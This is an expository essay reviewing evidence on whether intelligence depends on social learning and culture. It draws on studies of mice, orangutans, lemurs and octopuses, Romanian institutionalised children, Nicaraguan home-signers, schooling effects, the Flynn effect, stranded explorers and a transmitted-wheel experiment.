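Van Schaik and Burkart's version is about the ability to solve problems alone, and it assumes that animals have some general intelligence. An animal could instead have only a collection of specialized abilities. For example, a bird that remembers thousands of places where it has stored food may not have an unusually good memory for anything else.

Burkart and colleagues review studies that look for g, the common factor in test scores, within single animal species. The evidence is best for mice. Most studies find a common factor, which typically accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in scores, close to the figure for humans. Mice with high scores on this factor also did better at tasks that require something like reasoning, such as finding an efficient way to search a complex maze. Training the mice's working memory raised their scores.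 But one team found no common factor in 60 mice, and in a later study found one only after leaving out the control tasks.

The evidence from primates is thinner. One study found a factor that accounted for 48 percent of the variation among 30 rhesus macaques, and another found one in 22 cotton-top tamarins. In chimpanzees, the result has depended on the analysis. In 2010, Herrmann and others reanalysed the scores from their own battery and found no g in either the chimpanzees or the children. Psychologists have repeatedly found g in humans, so this result probably reflects the battery more than the chimpanzees. William Hopkins and colleagues then gave 13 of the tasks to 99 other chimpanzees, found a common factor, and estimated that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in it.

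A common factor doesn't prove general intelligence, as healthier animals might simply do better at everything. Burkart and colleagues accept that it isn't proof, and want researchers to check whether the factor predicts reasoning and flexible behaviour. Researchers have done this for mice but hardly at all for primates or birds. If the factor turns out to be general intelligence, mice would also be evidence against any strong claim that it requires culture, because they aren't known for rich traditions.

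Burkart and colleagues make a weaker claim, that general intelligence evolves more easily where the young can learn from others. They argue that an animal with general abilities could pay attention to countless things and respond to each in countless ways, and that most of these options would be useless and some dangerous. A specialized instinct avoids this problem because it ties one response to one kind of object. Learning from others is another way around it. A young ape learns what is worth attention by following its mother's gaze, and what to do by watching her extract food. Young orangutans are very wary of things they haven't seen their mothers or other familiar animals handle.

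On this account, being around others narrows what an animal has to search through, and the animal works out the rest with its own intelligence. Wild chimpanzees provide some evidence for this. Those from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from communities without tools do not. This shows an effect of culture within a lifetime, but not that culture made any species more intelligent over evolutionary time.

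### Two species of orangutan

The orangutan experiment addresses that evolutionary claim. Orangutans on Sumatra and Borneo separated about a million years ago. In similar habitats, Sumatran orangutans live at higher densities, tolerate company better, and have larger sets of learned skills. If the hypothesis is right, Sumatran orangutans should have evolved to be better problem-solvers, and they should still be better when the two species grow up in the same conditions.

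Forss and colleagues therefore tested zoo animals, 19 Sumatran and 14 Bornean, at nine European zoos. All were born in zoos and raised by their mothers. The orangutans took part individually, with no human nearby, which avoids many of the problems with the children's battery. They faced four pieces of equipment:

- A transparent box with fruit behind a hole too small for it. The orangutan had to stop reaching for the fruit and find a larger opening half a metre away.
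- A board with honey in two channels. A stick reached the honey in the straight channel, but the curved one required a bendable rope.
- A set of tubes in which pushing food one way delivered it and pushing it the other way dropped it into a trap.
- A board with black and white lids. Food was under one colour until the orangutan had learned which, and then under the other.

Sumatrans did better overall, and Borneans were not more likely to solve any of the tasks. After allowing for age, sex, group size and other differences, a Sumatran's odds of solving a task were more than six times a Bornean's. Sixfold odds would mean a Sumatran had about an 86 percent chance of solving a task that a Bornean had a 50 percent chance of solving, or a 40 percent chance if the Bornean's was 10 percent.

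The size of the effect is very uncertain because the sample was only 33 animals. The published estimate implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio of about 1.6 to 30. Some of the individual comparisons are also weak. For example, 56 percent of the Sumatrans and 38 percent of the Borneans learned the change of lid colour, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The Sumatrans seem to have succeeded partly through self-control. They took longer to taste an unfamiliar food (turquoise mashed potato with olives), opened fewer lids of the wrong colour, and were less inclined to hit, bite or push the equipment. Forss and colleagues suggest that this caution helped them focus on the relevant parts of a problem. Such caution fits the hypothesis, because an animal that relies on others for information can be wary of new things without losing much. But caution might have evolved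 on Sumatra for an unrelated reason and happened to help with puzzles.

Bornean females also have smaller brains than Sumatran females, by 2 to 3 percent in the two western subspecies and 14 percent in the eastern one. European zoos don't keep track of Bornean subspecies, so nobody knows whether any of the tested animals came from the east. Larger brains in Sumatrans wouldn't necessarily count against the hypothesis, which predicts that species with more to learn will evolve larger brains. But they would make it harder to rule out other causes, such as a better food supply that let Sumatrans support more brain tissue.

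The experiment is still the most direct evidence on Whiten's worry that copying might replace thinking. If copying did replace thinking, the more sociable species should have been worse at solving problems alone, but it was better. However, two species provide only one comparison for studying how species evolve, no matter how many animals take part.

### Brain size across the primates

Researchers who want to compare more than two species usually have to rely on brain size or on reports of behaviour in the wild. Simon Reader, Yfke Hager and Kevin Laland (2011) counted published reports of social learning, innovation, tool use and other flexible behaviour in each primate species. Species with many reports of one kind tended to have many of the others. They treat the common factor as a measure of general intelligence. Unlike g, which compares members of one species, this measure compares different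 species.

Measuring intelligence by counting reports gives results that agree moderately well with laboratory tests, although the counts depend partly on what researchers choose to study and publish. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, compared these counts across groups of related species with a score based on laboratory performance, and found that one accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in the other.

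A later analysis of data on 184 primate species by Sally Street and colleagues (2017) found more recorded social learning in species with larger brains and longer reproductive lives, according to *The reach of gene–culture coevolution in animals* (Whitehead, Laland and colleagues, 2019). The cultural hypotheses predict this pattern, but it would also appear if large brains evolved for some other reason and improved learning of every kind. Whitehead and colleagues add that such studies measure social learning fairly crudely.

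Also in 2017, Alex DeCasien and colleagues reported that diet, but not sociality, predicts primate brain size. Finding ripe fruit may take more memory and planning than finding leaves, and fruit also supplies more energy for a large brain. Susanne Shultz and Robin Dunbar object that the diet data conflict with other published figures and are categorized inconsistently. Dunbar has a stake in this dispute because he is the researcher most closely associated with the social brain hypothesis.

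Shultz and Dunbar also suggest why so many studies disagree. Researchers have used both absolute brain size and brain size relative to body size. A gorilla has a much larger brain than a squirrel monkey by the first measure, but a smaller one by the second. Shultz and Dunbar combined 44 published analyses and found that the choice of measure makes a big difference. Performance on cognitive tasks and flexible behaviour correlated with absolute brain size in eight of nine analyses, but with relative brain size in only three of nine. Social measures, such as group size, correlated with the neocortex ratio in all six analyses that used it, but with relative brain size in only seven of fifteen. The neocortex ratio compares the size of the brain's outer layer, which is heavily involved in reasoning and perception, with that of the rest of the brain. A diet of leaves correlated with a small relative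 brain size in six of seven analyses.

So a study of relative brain size is likely to find that diet matters, and a study of the neocortex is likely to find that social life does. They suggest that diet mostly determines how large a brain an animal can sustain, while social life determines what it needs the brain for. The evidence for the claim about diet is thin in places, because only two of the analyses tested whether ecology predicts absolute brain size. Many of the 44 also used the same brain measurements, so they aren't independent.

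Even if social life drove brain growth, it may not have done so through social learning. An animal in a large group has more individuals to learn from, but also more rivals and allies to keep track of. In *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, Dunbar and Shultz (2017) argue that keeping track of rivals and allies drove brain growth, and they make three objections to the social learning explanation.

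Dunbar and Shultz first object that van Schaik and Burkart's hypothesis doesn't explain why primates live in groups, which has drawbacks. This seems unfair, because van Schaik and Burkart take an animal's social life as given and consider its effects. The next objection relies on a study of six female baboons, in which those that ate best as yearlings later lived longer and had more offspring. Dunbar and Shultz infer that baboons learn to forage before weaning, too early for culture to have much influence. But a yearling baboon still depends on its mother, and the hypothesis emphasizes learning from the mother.

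The remaining objection, which is harder to answer, is that brain size varies gradually across the primates, while most species show hardly any innovation or traditions and a few, such as the great apes, show a lot. Something that occurs in only a few species can't explain differences in brain size among the rest. Defenders could reply that simple social learning, such as a youngster eating what its mother eats, is far more common than the striking behaviour reported in the literature. That may be true, but the databases weren't designed to test it.

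Lemurs that live in larger groups don't have larger brains, so experiments on them can separate the effects of group size and brain size. *Group Size Predicts Social but Not Nonsocial Cognition in Lemurs* (MacLean, Sandel and colleagues, 2013) compared six species with typical group sizes from 3 to about 16. In the social task, a lemur could steal food from either of two people, only one of whom could see it. In 75 percent of trials, ring-tailed lemurs, which live in the largest groups, stole from the person who couldn't see. Ruffed lemurs, which live in small groups, did so in 48 percent, no better than chance. Across the six species, group size predicted success at stealing but not performance on a non-social test of self-control, and brain size predicted neither.

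This doesn't fit well with the idea that abilities which evolve for social life also improve other kinds of thinking. It also differs from the orangutan result, where the more sociable species had more self-control. The two studies may not conflict, since group size is a poor measure of how much an animal learns from others, and six species is a small sample. But if the lemur pattern holds more widely, living in groups improves animals' social skills and has little effect on the rest of their intelligence.

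### The octopus

Octopuses are the hardest case for the hypothesis. Most meet others of their kind only to mate, and they have no contact with their parents or offspring. They also live short lives and have many predators. Yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrate, and they use tools, play, explore unfamiliar objects and recognize individual humans. Holekamp and Miikkulainen conclude that octopuses have considerable general intelligence without any opportunity for social learning.

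They prefer another explanation, the cognitive buffer hypothesis. When conditions are new or unpredictable, an animal with fixed habits may starve or get eaten, while a flexible one can find another food or hiding place. Natural selection can therefore favour general intelligence directly, even in solitary species. Dunbar and Shultz say several studies of birds and primates fit this idea. They report that species with more foraging innovations have larger brains and that this helps them survive in difficult habitats.

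Burkart and colleagues reply that such a buffer would benefit a great many species, so the theory doesn't explain why so few are highly intelligent. They argue that most species can't support a large brain, because exploring alone rarely brings benefits and can end in injury or poisoning. If learning from others reduces these drawbacks, the two hypotheses are compatible.

This doesn't explain the octopus, which seems to have evolved its intelligence without the help of social learning. Burkart and colleagues accept that it looks like an exception, as do the mustelids, the family of weasels and badgers, which leave their mothers very young and then live alone. The researchers suggest that exploration must bring such animals unusually large rewards or unusually small risks, which further studies could check. They also want broader tests, in case the octopus has impressive specialized skills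 but no general intelligence. That is reasonable, but they would have to test apes the same way, and the evidence for g in chimpanzees is itself mixed.

Octopuses can apparently learn by watching other octopuses, a finding that Burkart and colleagues call puzzling. Octopuses live alone, so they would have had little reason to evolve a special ability for this. The most likely explanation is that they learn from each other with the same general learning ability they use for everything else. Van Schaik and Burkart propose that social learning leads to general intelligence, but this finding suggests that general intelligence can also evolve first, with social learning as a by-product. The link between brain size and social learning in primates could have arisen either way.

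Defenders of the hypothesis might still argue that intelligence of this kind can't develop very far. In partial support, Burkart and colleagues note that a solitary animal's inventions die with it, and its descendants inherit only the ability to make such inventions again. Each octopus has to start from nothing. This limits how much octopuses can learn over generations, but not how well one octopus can solve a new problem. It might limit their intelligence indirectly, if an animal that learns alone and dies young would gain too little from a larger brain. In that case, solitude and a short life would both be part of the reason, and nobody has found a way to tell how much each contributes.

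## Can a human child become intelligent without other people?

A human baby can't look after itself, so any child who lives long enough to take a test has had some human company. Nobody can therefore directly check the prediction by Herrmann and colleagues that a child growing up outside any culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

The evidence comes instead from people who had almost no human contact as children, or who lacked a steady carer, a language or schooling. Its implications depend on which abilities they lack. Low scores on every kind of test would suggest that general intelligence needs other people. An inability to count would show only that counting is a tool people have to learn, and trouble working out what others believe would show a lack of social skill.

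### Extreme isolation

The best-known case is an American girl, born in 1957, whom researchers called Genie. When she was about 20 months old, her father began keeping her in a locked room, where he usually strapped her to a child's toilet or tied her up in a crib. He forbade anyone to interact with her. When the authorities took charge of her in November 1970, she was 13 and had no language. Hospital staff started teaching her English, and she gradually began to learn and use it.

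Genie's case seems to fit the prediction, but it is weak evidence. Her father also left her severely malnourished and with almost nothing to look at or do, and years of hunger and abuse can harm a child's brain even if she has people to learn from. Nobody knows how she would have developed in an ordinary home. We can't tell from one child which of these possible causes did the damage.

### Children in institutions

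The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoids much of this problem because it assigned children to better care at random. It began in 2001, when Romania had tens of thousands of children in institutions. *Stress sensitization among severely neglected children and protection by social enrichment* describes the design. Researchers recruited 136 children from six institutions, at an average age of 22 months, after a paediatrician had excluded those with genetic syndromes, fetal alcohol syndrome or an abnormal head size. They then drew names from a hat to decide which children would go to foster families that the researchers had found and trained, and which would stay in institutional care. Another 72 children who had always lived with their own families served as a comparison.

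In *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, Humphreys, King and colleagues report results at age 18 for 95 of the 136 and 40 of the comparison group. They counted each person in the group the draw had assigned them to, regardless of where that person had lived since.

| Average score at 18 | Stayed in institutional care | Foster care | Never in an institution |
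| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full IQ | 65 | 73 | 95 |
| Verbal comprehension | 66 | 76 | 95 |
| Processing speed | 72 | 79 | 96 |
| Perceptual reasoning | 71 | 77 | 96 |
| Working memory | 74 | 82 | 97 |

Foster care raised IQ by an estimated 9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 1 to 17. The benefit was clearest for verbal comprehension and processing speed, and the differences in perceptual reasoning and working memory could be due to chance. Earlier rounds of testing had found gains of 5 to 9 points, so the effect didn't fade, even though the researchers had handed the foster care network over to local authorities when the children were four and a half. Children who entered foster care younger tended to score higher, but age at placement explained only about 6 percent of the variation in their scores.

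The gap between the children who had been in institutions and those who never had is much larger, at about 26 points, and it appears on all four parts of the test, which looks like a loss of general ability. But children were not randomly assigned to enter institutions in the first place, and the two groups may also have differed in things like nutrition and care before birth.

The children in institutions still had contact with people and culture through staff and other children, but they got little close attention from any one adult. Humphreys and colleagues estimate that the quality of early caregiving explains about half of the benefit of foster care, and that an alternative measure, how securely the child was attached to a carer, explains 71 percent. They suggest that the emotional side of the relationship may matter more than mental stimulation, though they can't rule out better food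 or schools.

If they are right, a child needs other people to develop general intelligence, but not mainly to copy their skills. Some evidence from the brain also suggests this. *Can Children Catch up from the Consequences of Undernourishment?* describes adults whom British families had adopted as children from Romanian orphanages. Their brains had an abnormal structure, which partly explained their lower IQs. Learning also shapes the brain, so missed lessons may have contributed, but the damage seems to go beyond missing knowledge. The results support the claim that human intelligence can't develop properly without care, but they are much weaker evidence about whether it can develop without culture.

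### Growing up without a language

Some deaf people have had caring families but no language. At least 90 percent of deaf children have hearing parents, and a child without access to a sign language may also be unable to learn the family's speech. Such children invent their own gestures, which researchers call home sign.

Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, tested four adult home-signers in Nicaragua, aged 20 to 29. None had attended school regularly, but all had jobs, earned money and spent time with hearing friends and relatives. They did as well as their hearing siblings and friends on a test of mental rotation, which involves imagining an object turned to a new position. This is only one test, but it shows no sign of a general loss of ability.

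The home-signers had more trouble with numbers. They used their fingers to communicate about quantities, but often only roughly. One held up nine fingers when retelling a story about ten sheep in a pen. When they looked at cards showing more than three objects, with as much time as they wanted, they gave the exact number in 44 percent of trials. In other tasks, they had to match the experimenter's number of poker chips or knocks on the fist. They were right 93 percent of the time for up to three items and 33 percent of the time for more, although their wrong answers were usually close.

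Spaepen and colleagues gave the same tasks to four hearing Nicaraguans with no schooling and to two deaf users of American Sign Language. On the larger sets, the two groups were right 91 and 94 percent of the time, because they counted. So neither deafness nor lack of school explains the home-signers' difficulty. Unlike both groups, the home-signers lacked a language, and with it a list of number words to recite in order.

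The home-signers did understand that a set has an exact number. In one test, the experimenter put some objects in a box and held up the matching number of fingers. She then either took one object out, doubled the number, stirred the objects or left them alone. The home-signers repeated her gesture in 97 percent of the trials where the number hadn't changed, and in none where it had. They knew that taking one object away leaves a different number, but had no reliable way to work out what that number was. They also handled money competently. Most could judge, for example, whether nine 10-unit coins were worth more than a 100-unit note.

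These adults lacked a particular tool. They had spent their whole lives among people who count, in an economy that relies on exact numbers, yet none of them had worked out how to count. Earlier studies had found similar difficulties among the Pirahã and Mundurukú, two Amazonian peoples whose languages lack words for large exact numbers. Having little need for exact numbers in daily life might explain those earlier results, but it doesn't explain the Nicaraguan one. Four people is a very small sample, but the difference between 33 and 91 percent is large.

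The later paper *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* found that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who got their first language late also had trouble with very small quantities, which people can recognize without counting. If that result holds up, language helps with number in more ways than by supplying words for counting, although the adult home-signers did well with sets of up to three.

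### Understanding what others believe

Psychologists test theory of mind with false-belief tasks. In one version, a child watches someone put a toy in a box and leave the room, and then watches another person move it to a drawer. The psychologist asks the child where the first person will look for the toy. A child who answers "in the box" understands that people can believe something untrue. Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, reports that most children get this right by the age of 4 or 5, but that deaf children without access to a sign language often don't until 9 or 10.

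Deaf people in Nicaragua created a language within living memory, which offers an unusual way to study the role of language. According to *The organization of verb meaning in Lengua de Señas Nicaragüense (LSN)*, deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another before the 1970s. A school in Managua opened in 1974 with 25 deaf pupils, and by 1983 it had 251. The first cohort arrived with only their home signs and built a simple shared language from them. Younger children learned this language from the first cohort and made it richer.

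*Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding* (Pyers and Senghas, 2009) compared the first cohort of signers, by then adults, with younger signers, using a picture task that needed very few words. The older group rarely used signs for thinking or knowing, and they failed the task. The younger group had more of these signs and did better. Two years later, many of the older signers had learned such signs, and their understanding of false beliefs had improved. Because the older signers had initially failed despite decades of social experience, Pyers and Senghas conclude that language contributes something that social experience alone doesn't.

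*Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding* (Gagne and Coppola, 2017) extended the comparison to four adult home-signers, some of whom may also have taken the number tests. They had no trouble with simpler problems about other people's points of view. For example, with a card showing a cat on one side and a cap on the other, they knew which picture the person opposite could see.

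The false-belief tasks used participants' own experience instead of stories. In the first, participants chose the best of three plates of cookies and discovered that the four cookies on the fullest plate were fake. Then, for a small payment, they predicted which plate a newcomer would choose. In the second, they discovered that a matchbox held a key and predicted whether a newcomer would pair the box with something to light or something to unlock.

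| Number who passed | Home-signers | First-cohort signers | Hearing adults with little or no schooling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cookies | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

The home-signers' failure is less informative than it looks, because half or more of the hearing adults also failed, despite having spoken Spanish all their lives. These adults presumably know that others can be mistaken, so either schooling matters as well as language, or the task is hard for some unrelated reason. The sample is also tiny. Of the twelve home-signers and hearing adults combined, four passed the cookie task. If those four had been chosen at random, there would still be a one in seven chance that none was a home-signer.

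Gagne and Coppola also found less improvement with age than Pyers and Senghas did. Five of their six first-cohort signers had taken the same tasks about ten years earlier, and they did no better the second time. It is also unclear what failure means. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, so a home-signer might assume that a hearing newcomer knows about the fake cookies. Tager-Flusberg expects that deaf adults who fail such tasks would still show some understanding if researchers tracked where they looked, and Gagne and Coppola want to see this kind of test.

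Evidence from children strengthens the case that language matters. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reviews studies of deaf children whose language was delayed by several years. These children were also late to understand that people can hold false beliefs, even when tested on tasks with almost no words. Their understanding depended on their vocabulary and on whether they could follow sentences like "she thinks that it's raining". So a child without language probably loses some social skill, most likely the ability to reason explicitly about beliefs, but keeps much of ordinary social understanding.

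### What home-signers invent

Home-signers can also be used to argue for the opposite view, since they invent so much. *Creating a communication system from scratch* points out that these children communicate even with no usable language around them. They build up a vocabulary of gestures, and some of their systems have grammatical features such as subjects. *Emergent Morphology in Child Homesign* studied four deaf children with an average age of about eight. Each had a different system, but all four had developed, without being taught, a way of building number into their gestures, similar to the plural endings of spoken languages.

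This suggests that children do more than absorb what others give them. They have a strong tendency to create structure, which is an intelligent achievement, but they don't do it alone. *The relevance of words and the language/communication divide* describes how the child and the family settle the meaning of a gesture through use. When relatives misunderstand a gesture, the child changes it or gives it up.

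A home-signer's system also stays limited, and evidence from Nicaragua suggests this is because improvements can spread to almost no one else. Gagne and Coppola note that hearing relatives use the gestures only with the deaf person, never with one another, and don't fully share the system. Once hundreds of deaf children were together in one school, they and their successors produced a full language within a few decades. This is close to a natural experiment on cumulative culture because similar children, with similar inventiveness, got much further when others could adopt and build on their inventions.

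### What a year of school does

Missing school is a much smaller loss than missing care or language, so its effects should be smaller, but there is much more data on them. Clever children tend to stay in school longer, so comparing people with more and less education would exaggerate the effect of schooling. Researchers therefore look for cases where something other than intelligence decided how much schooling people got.

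The psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined 142 estimates from 42 data sets, covering more than 600,000 people. As *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer’s disease* summarizes their results, an extra year of education raised IQ by about 1 to 5 points. The figure depends on the research design:

- **Starting school a year earlier: 5.23 points.** These studies compare children born just before and just after the cut-off date for entry. They are nearly the same age, but one has had an extra year of school.
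- **An extra year of basic education: 2.06 points.** These studies use changes in the law. Norway, for example, raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine at different times in different areas between 1955 and 1972.
- **An extra year of higher education: 1.20 points.** These studies compare people who had similar scores before their education diverged.

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* argues that the estimate for higher education is too high. Test scores are imperfect, so two students with the same early score can differ in ability. The more able one is more likely to go on to university and to do better on the later test, so the difference in ability looks like an effect of university. The estimates for earlier schooling don't have this weakness. But the effect of a year seems to shrink as education goes on, so twelve years of schooling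 can't be assumed to add 60 points at 5 points a year.

Schooling may improve particular skills rather than general ability. In *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015) found that more education was associated with better scores on specific tests, but not with a rise in g, the general factor of intelligence. Those specific skills may include more than school knowledge, however. In *Schooling substantially improves intelligence*, Judd, Sauce and Klingberg (2022) studied 6,567 children aged 9 to 11 and found that schooling improved working memory, crystallised intelligence and fluid intelligence, which isn't supposed to depend on what someone has learned.

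### Genes, and a century of rising scores

One objection to giving other people so much credit is that intelligence is substantially heritable. Within a society, genetic differences explain a large share of the differences in test scores. If upbringing were so important, we would expect genes to matter less.

Heritability concerns differences between people, and something everyone has can't explain a difference. If every child in a country learns to count, differences in how well they do arithmetic might be mostly genetic, even though, as the home-signers suggest, few or none of them would count without having learned the number words. High heritability is therefore compatible with a large role for culture. Judd and colleagues found that schooling and a genetic score each had an effect, and that schooling helped children by about the same amount whatever their genetic score. Two years of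 schooling made more difference than the inequalities captured by the score, though such scores capture only part of what genes do.

Changes in IQ over time show the limits of heritability more clearly. Average scores rose by about 3 points per decade over the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect. Genes change far too slowly to explain this. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* reports that fluid intelligence rose about twice as much as crystallised intelligence, which would be surprising if scores rose mainly because people had learned more facts. The usual explanations are better schooling, nutrition and medical care, and only schooling is social learning. Scores have reportedly fallen recently in some countries, including Norway.

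Researchers disagree about whether general intelligence itself rose. If the rise were entirely in g, scores should have improved most on the tests most closely tied to g. Giangrande, Womack and colleagues (2026), in *To g or Not to g?*, checked this with the scores of 1,187 twins from around Louisville, Kentucky, who took tests at ages 7 to 15 between 1957 and 1999. Overall scores rose by the usual 3 points per decade, but eight of the eleven subtests didn't improve by the amount their ties to g would predict. For example, scores rose more than predicted for putting pictures in order and less than predicted for vocabulary. In Austria between 2005 and 2018, scores rose while the correlations between different tests weakened.

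Some researchers call such gains "hollow", meaning that people got better at certain tests without becoming more intelligent. Giangrande and colleagues reply that g shouldn't be equated with intelligence. They argue that iodine deficiency and brain injuries also cause losses that don't track g exactly, and nobody dismisses those losses as hollow.

That seems right, but the gains can't all be general ability either. Three points a decade adds up to 30 points over a century, so by the standards of 2000 the average person in 1900 would have had an IQ of about 70. That is slightly below the foster care group in Bucharest, and few people would believe that the average adult in 1900 was that impaired. More likely, much of the rise came from habits of thought that schools and modern work encourage, such as sorting things into abstract categories. These habits help with some kinds of new problem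 much more than with others.

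## How much of what humans can do belongs to the group?

People had settled almost every kind of land habitat long before there were schools. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) write in *The cultural niche* that modern humans left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, reached the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago, and were near the southern tip of South America by 13,000 years ago. Local genetic changes explain only a small part of this spread. People mostly relied on clothes, shelters, weapons and techniques suited to each place, and researchers disagree about how people acquired them.

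### Working things out or passing things on

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), argues that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", meaning that they make a living by causal reasoning and cooperation. Almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism with defences such as speed, armour or poison. Other predators need many generations to evolve a way around a new defence, but a person who can reason about causes may get around it in an afternoon, by building a trap or soaking the poison out of a root.

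Pinker's example is the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognize an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance. They fill it with smoke from burning pieces of old termite nest, seal the other exits where smoke comes out, and put their ears to the ground to find where to dig. On one hunt they dug several holes and found nothing. One man then tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the burrow while the others listened for the knot. He laid the vine along the ground to mark the distance, and they found the armadillo on the next attempt. Pinker accepts that the hunters had inherited some of these methods and improvised others.

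Boyd and his co-authors think this overstates what individual reasoning can do. They ask readers to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where the winter months average between −25 and −35 °C. The Inuit there made clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. To catch a seal, a hunter found a breathing hole in the ice, smelled it to check that it was still in use, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler. He covered most of the hole with snow, left a bit of down over the opening, and stood still, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. The Inuit had no good wood for bows, so they used driftwood, horn and antler, and lashed a web of sinew to the back, where a bending bow stretches most. A newcomer would also need to know about lamps, snow houses, dogs and the colours of safe ice, and would freeze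 or starve before working out even a small part of this.

"The Cultural Niche" (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) argues that people rely on knowledge their groups have built up through small improvements over generations, often without knowing why it works. In Fiji, for example, pregnant women avoid certain fish that may contain dangerous toxins. These taboos reduce poisoning, but the women who share them give quite different reasons for them.

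The two positions overlap. Pinker includes learning from others in his account, and Boyd and colleagues think people probably do reason about causes better than chimpanzees. They disagree about whether techniques improve because somebody understands them. Boyd and colleagues also object that Pinker's side treats copying mainly as an easy way to spread discoveries. By the reasoning behind Rogers' paradox, copying that only saves effort leaves a population no better adapted than before. To make the population better adapted, copying has to help create knowledge, for instance by letting each generation begin with a better bow than the last one did.

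### Stranded explorers

Failed expeditions come close to testing what intelligent adults can work out in an unfamiliar place. In 1845 Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, left Britain with two ships, a large library and three years' food to find the Northwest Passage. The following year, ice trapped the ships near King William Island. When food ran short, the crews tried to escape on foot. According to Boyd, in *Culture*, all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years and where the local name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat".

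The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island, starting in 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, the Inuit of the area, who taught him to drive a dog sled, catch seals and make warm clothes from animal skins. His party survived both winters and went on to make the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

Boyd and colleagues attribute the difference to what Amundsen had learned. But Amundsen also had plentiful supplies and only six men with him, while Franklin's expedition had more than a hundred to feed. The Netsilik lived in small groups, and even expert seal hunters might not have been able to feed a hundred people from one stretch of ice. Franklin's men were also ill with scurvy and perhaps with lead poisoning from their tinned food, which probably made it harder for them to think clearly. These differences could explain why so many of Franklin's men died,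 but they don't as easily explain why not even a small party managed to live off the land.

Robert Burke and William Wills crossed Australia from south to north in 1860 and 1861. When they got back to their depot at Cooper Creek, their support party had left only hours earlier. With their companion John King, they tried to live on nardoo, a fern whose spore cases the local Yandruwandha people ground into flour. Burke and Wills ate plenty of it but kept getting weaker, and died. A common explanation is that raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1, and that the Yandruwandha prepared it in ways that made it safer. If so, the explorers had copied what the Yandruwandha ate but not how they prepared it. But they were already exhausted and short of other food, so nobody can be sure that nardoo killed them. King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in and fed him.

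These explorers all had a culture. They had learned to navigate, sail and ride, but those skills were little use for finding food where they were stranded. They also had a couple of years at most. Their deaths are good evidence that outsiders can't quickly recreate local knowledge, but not that clever people starting from nothing would fail over several generations. The ancestors of the Netsilik must have invented these techniques or adapted them from somewhere.

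The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better test, because they had the right background and plenty of time. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older, most knowledgeable members, and by custom the survivors buried the dead with their possessions. Afterwards the group had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fishing. They remembered these tools but couldn't make them. For about 40 years they couldn't hunt caribou and caught few of the char that filled the local streams, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, migrants from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and the population grew again. It is hard to explain why they had gone without these tools except by lost knowledge.

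### A wheel that improved without being understood

Nobody recorded how most traditional tools developed, so researchers have tried to watch a technology improve in the laboratory. Maxime Derex and colleagues did this in 2019 with a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. It had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out, and French students had five tries at arranging the weights to make it faster. The students worked in chains of five, and each student after the first saw the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Afterwards everyone took a ten-question test, judging in each question which of two wheels would be faster.

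Across 14 chains, average speed on the final try rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first student to about 146 for the fifth, which cut the time for a run from 29 seconds to 25. The fastest possible speed was about 154. Test scores did not improve. The first students averaged 4.6 out of 10 and the fifth students 4.5, while guessing would have earned 3.3.

In another 14 chains, the students could also pass on a written theory, but this made no clear difference to the wheel's speed. That speed depends on how close the weights are to the hub and where the wheel's centre of mass is when it starts to roll. Most theories covered only one of these factors or neither. Students who inherited a theory about one factor learned more about it and less about the other, apparently because they stopped experimenting with the other.

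François Osiurak and colleagues suspected that the test was flawed because it offered a third answer, "no difference", which was never correct. Students who expected all three answers to come up equally often would have lost marks by choosing it. In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, the team describes how they rebuilt the equipment in Lyon, removed that option, and found that understanding rose along with speed.

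In *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster. People's scores on the paired-wheel test were unrelated to the speed of their own wheels, but people who wrote better theories built faster wheels, and the theories improved over the first four generations. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the original test measured the wrong skill, because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them. These results are decent evidence that people understood more than the first experiment suggested. But each person had read the previous person's theory, so some of that understanding came from culture.

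In Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, the cognitive scientist Olivier Morin replies that incomplete understanding is still understanding. The students avoided arrangements that would have made the wheel worse in both respects, so they weren't sliding the weights around at random.

Understanding probably matters more when conditions change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* argues that someone who copies a technique without knowing why it works often can't adapt it when the usual materials run out. The wheel experiment couldn't show this because the track and weights stayed the same throughout.

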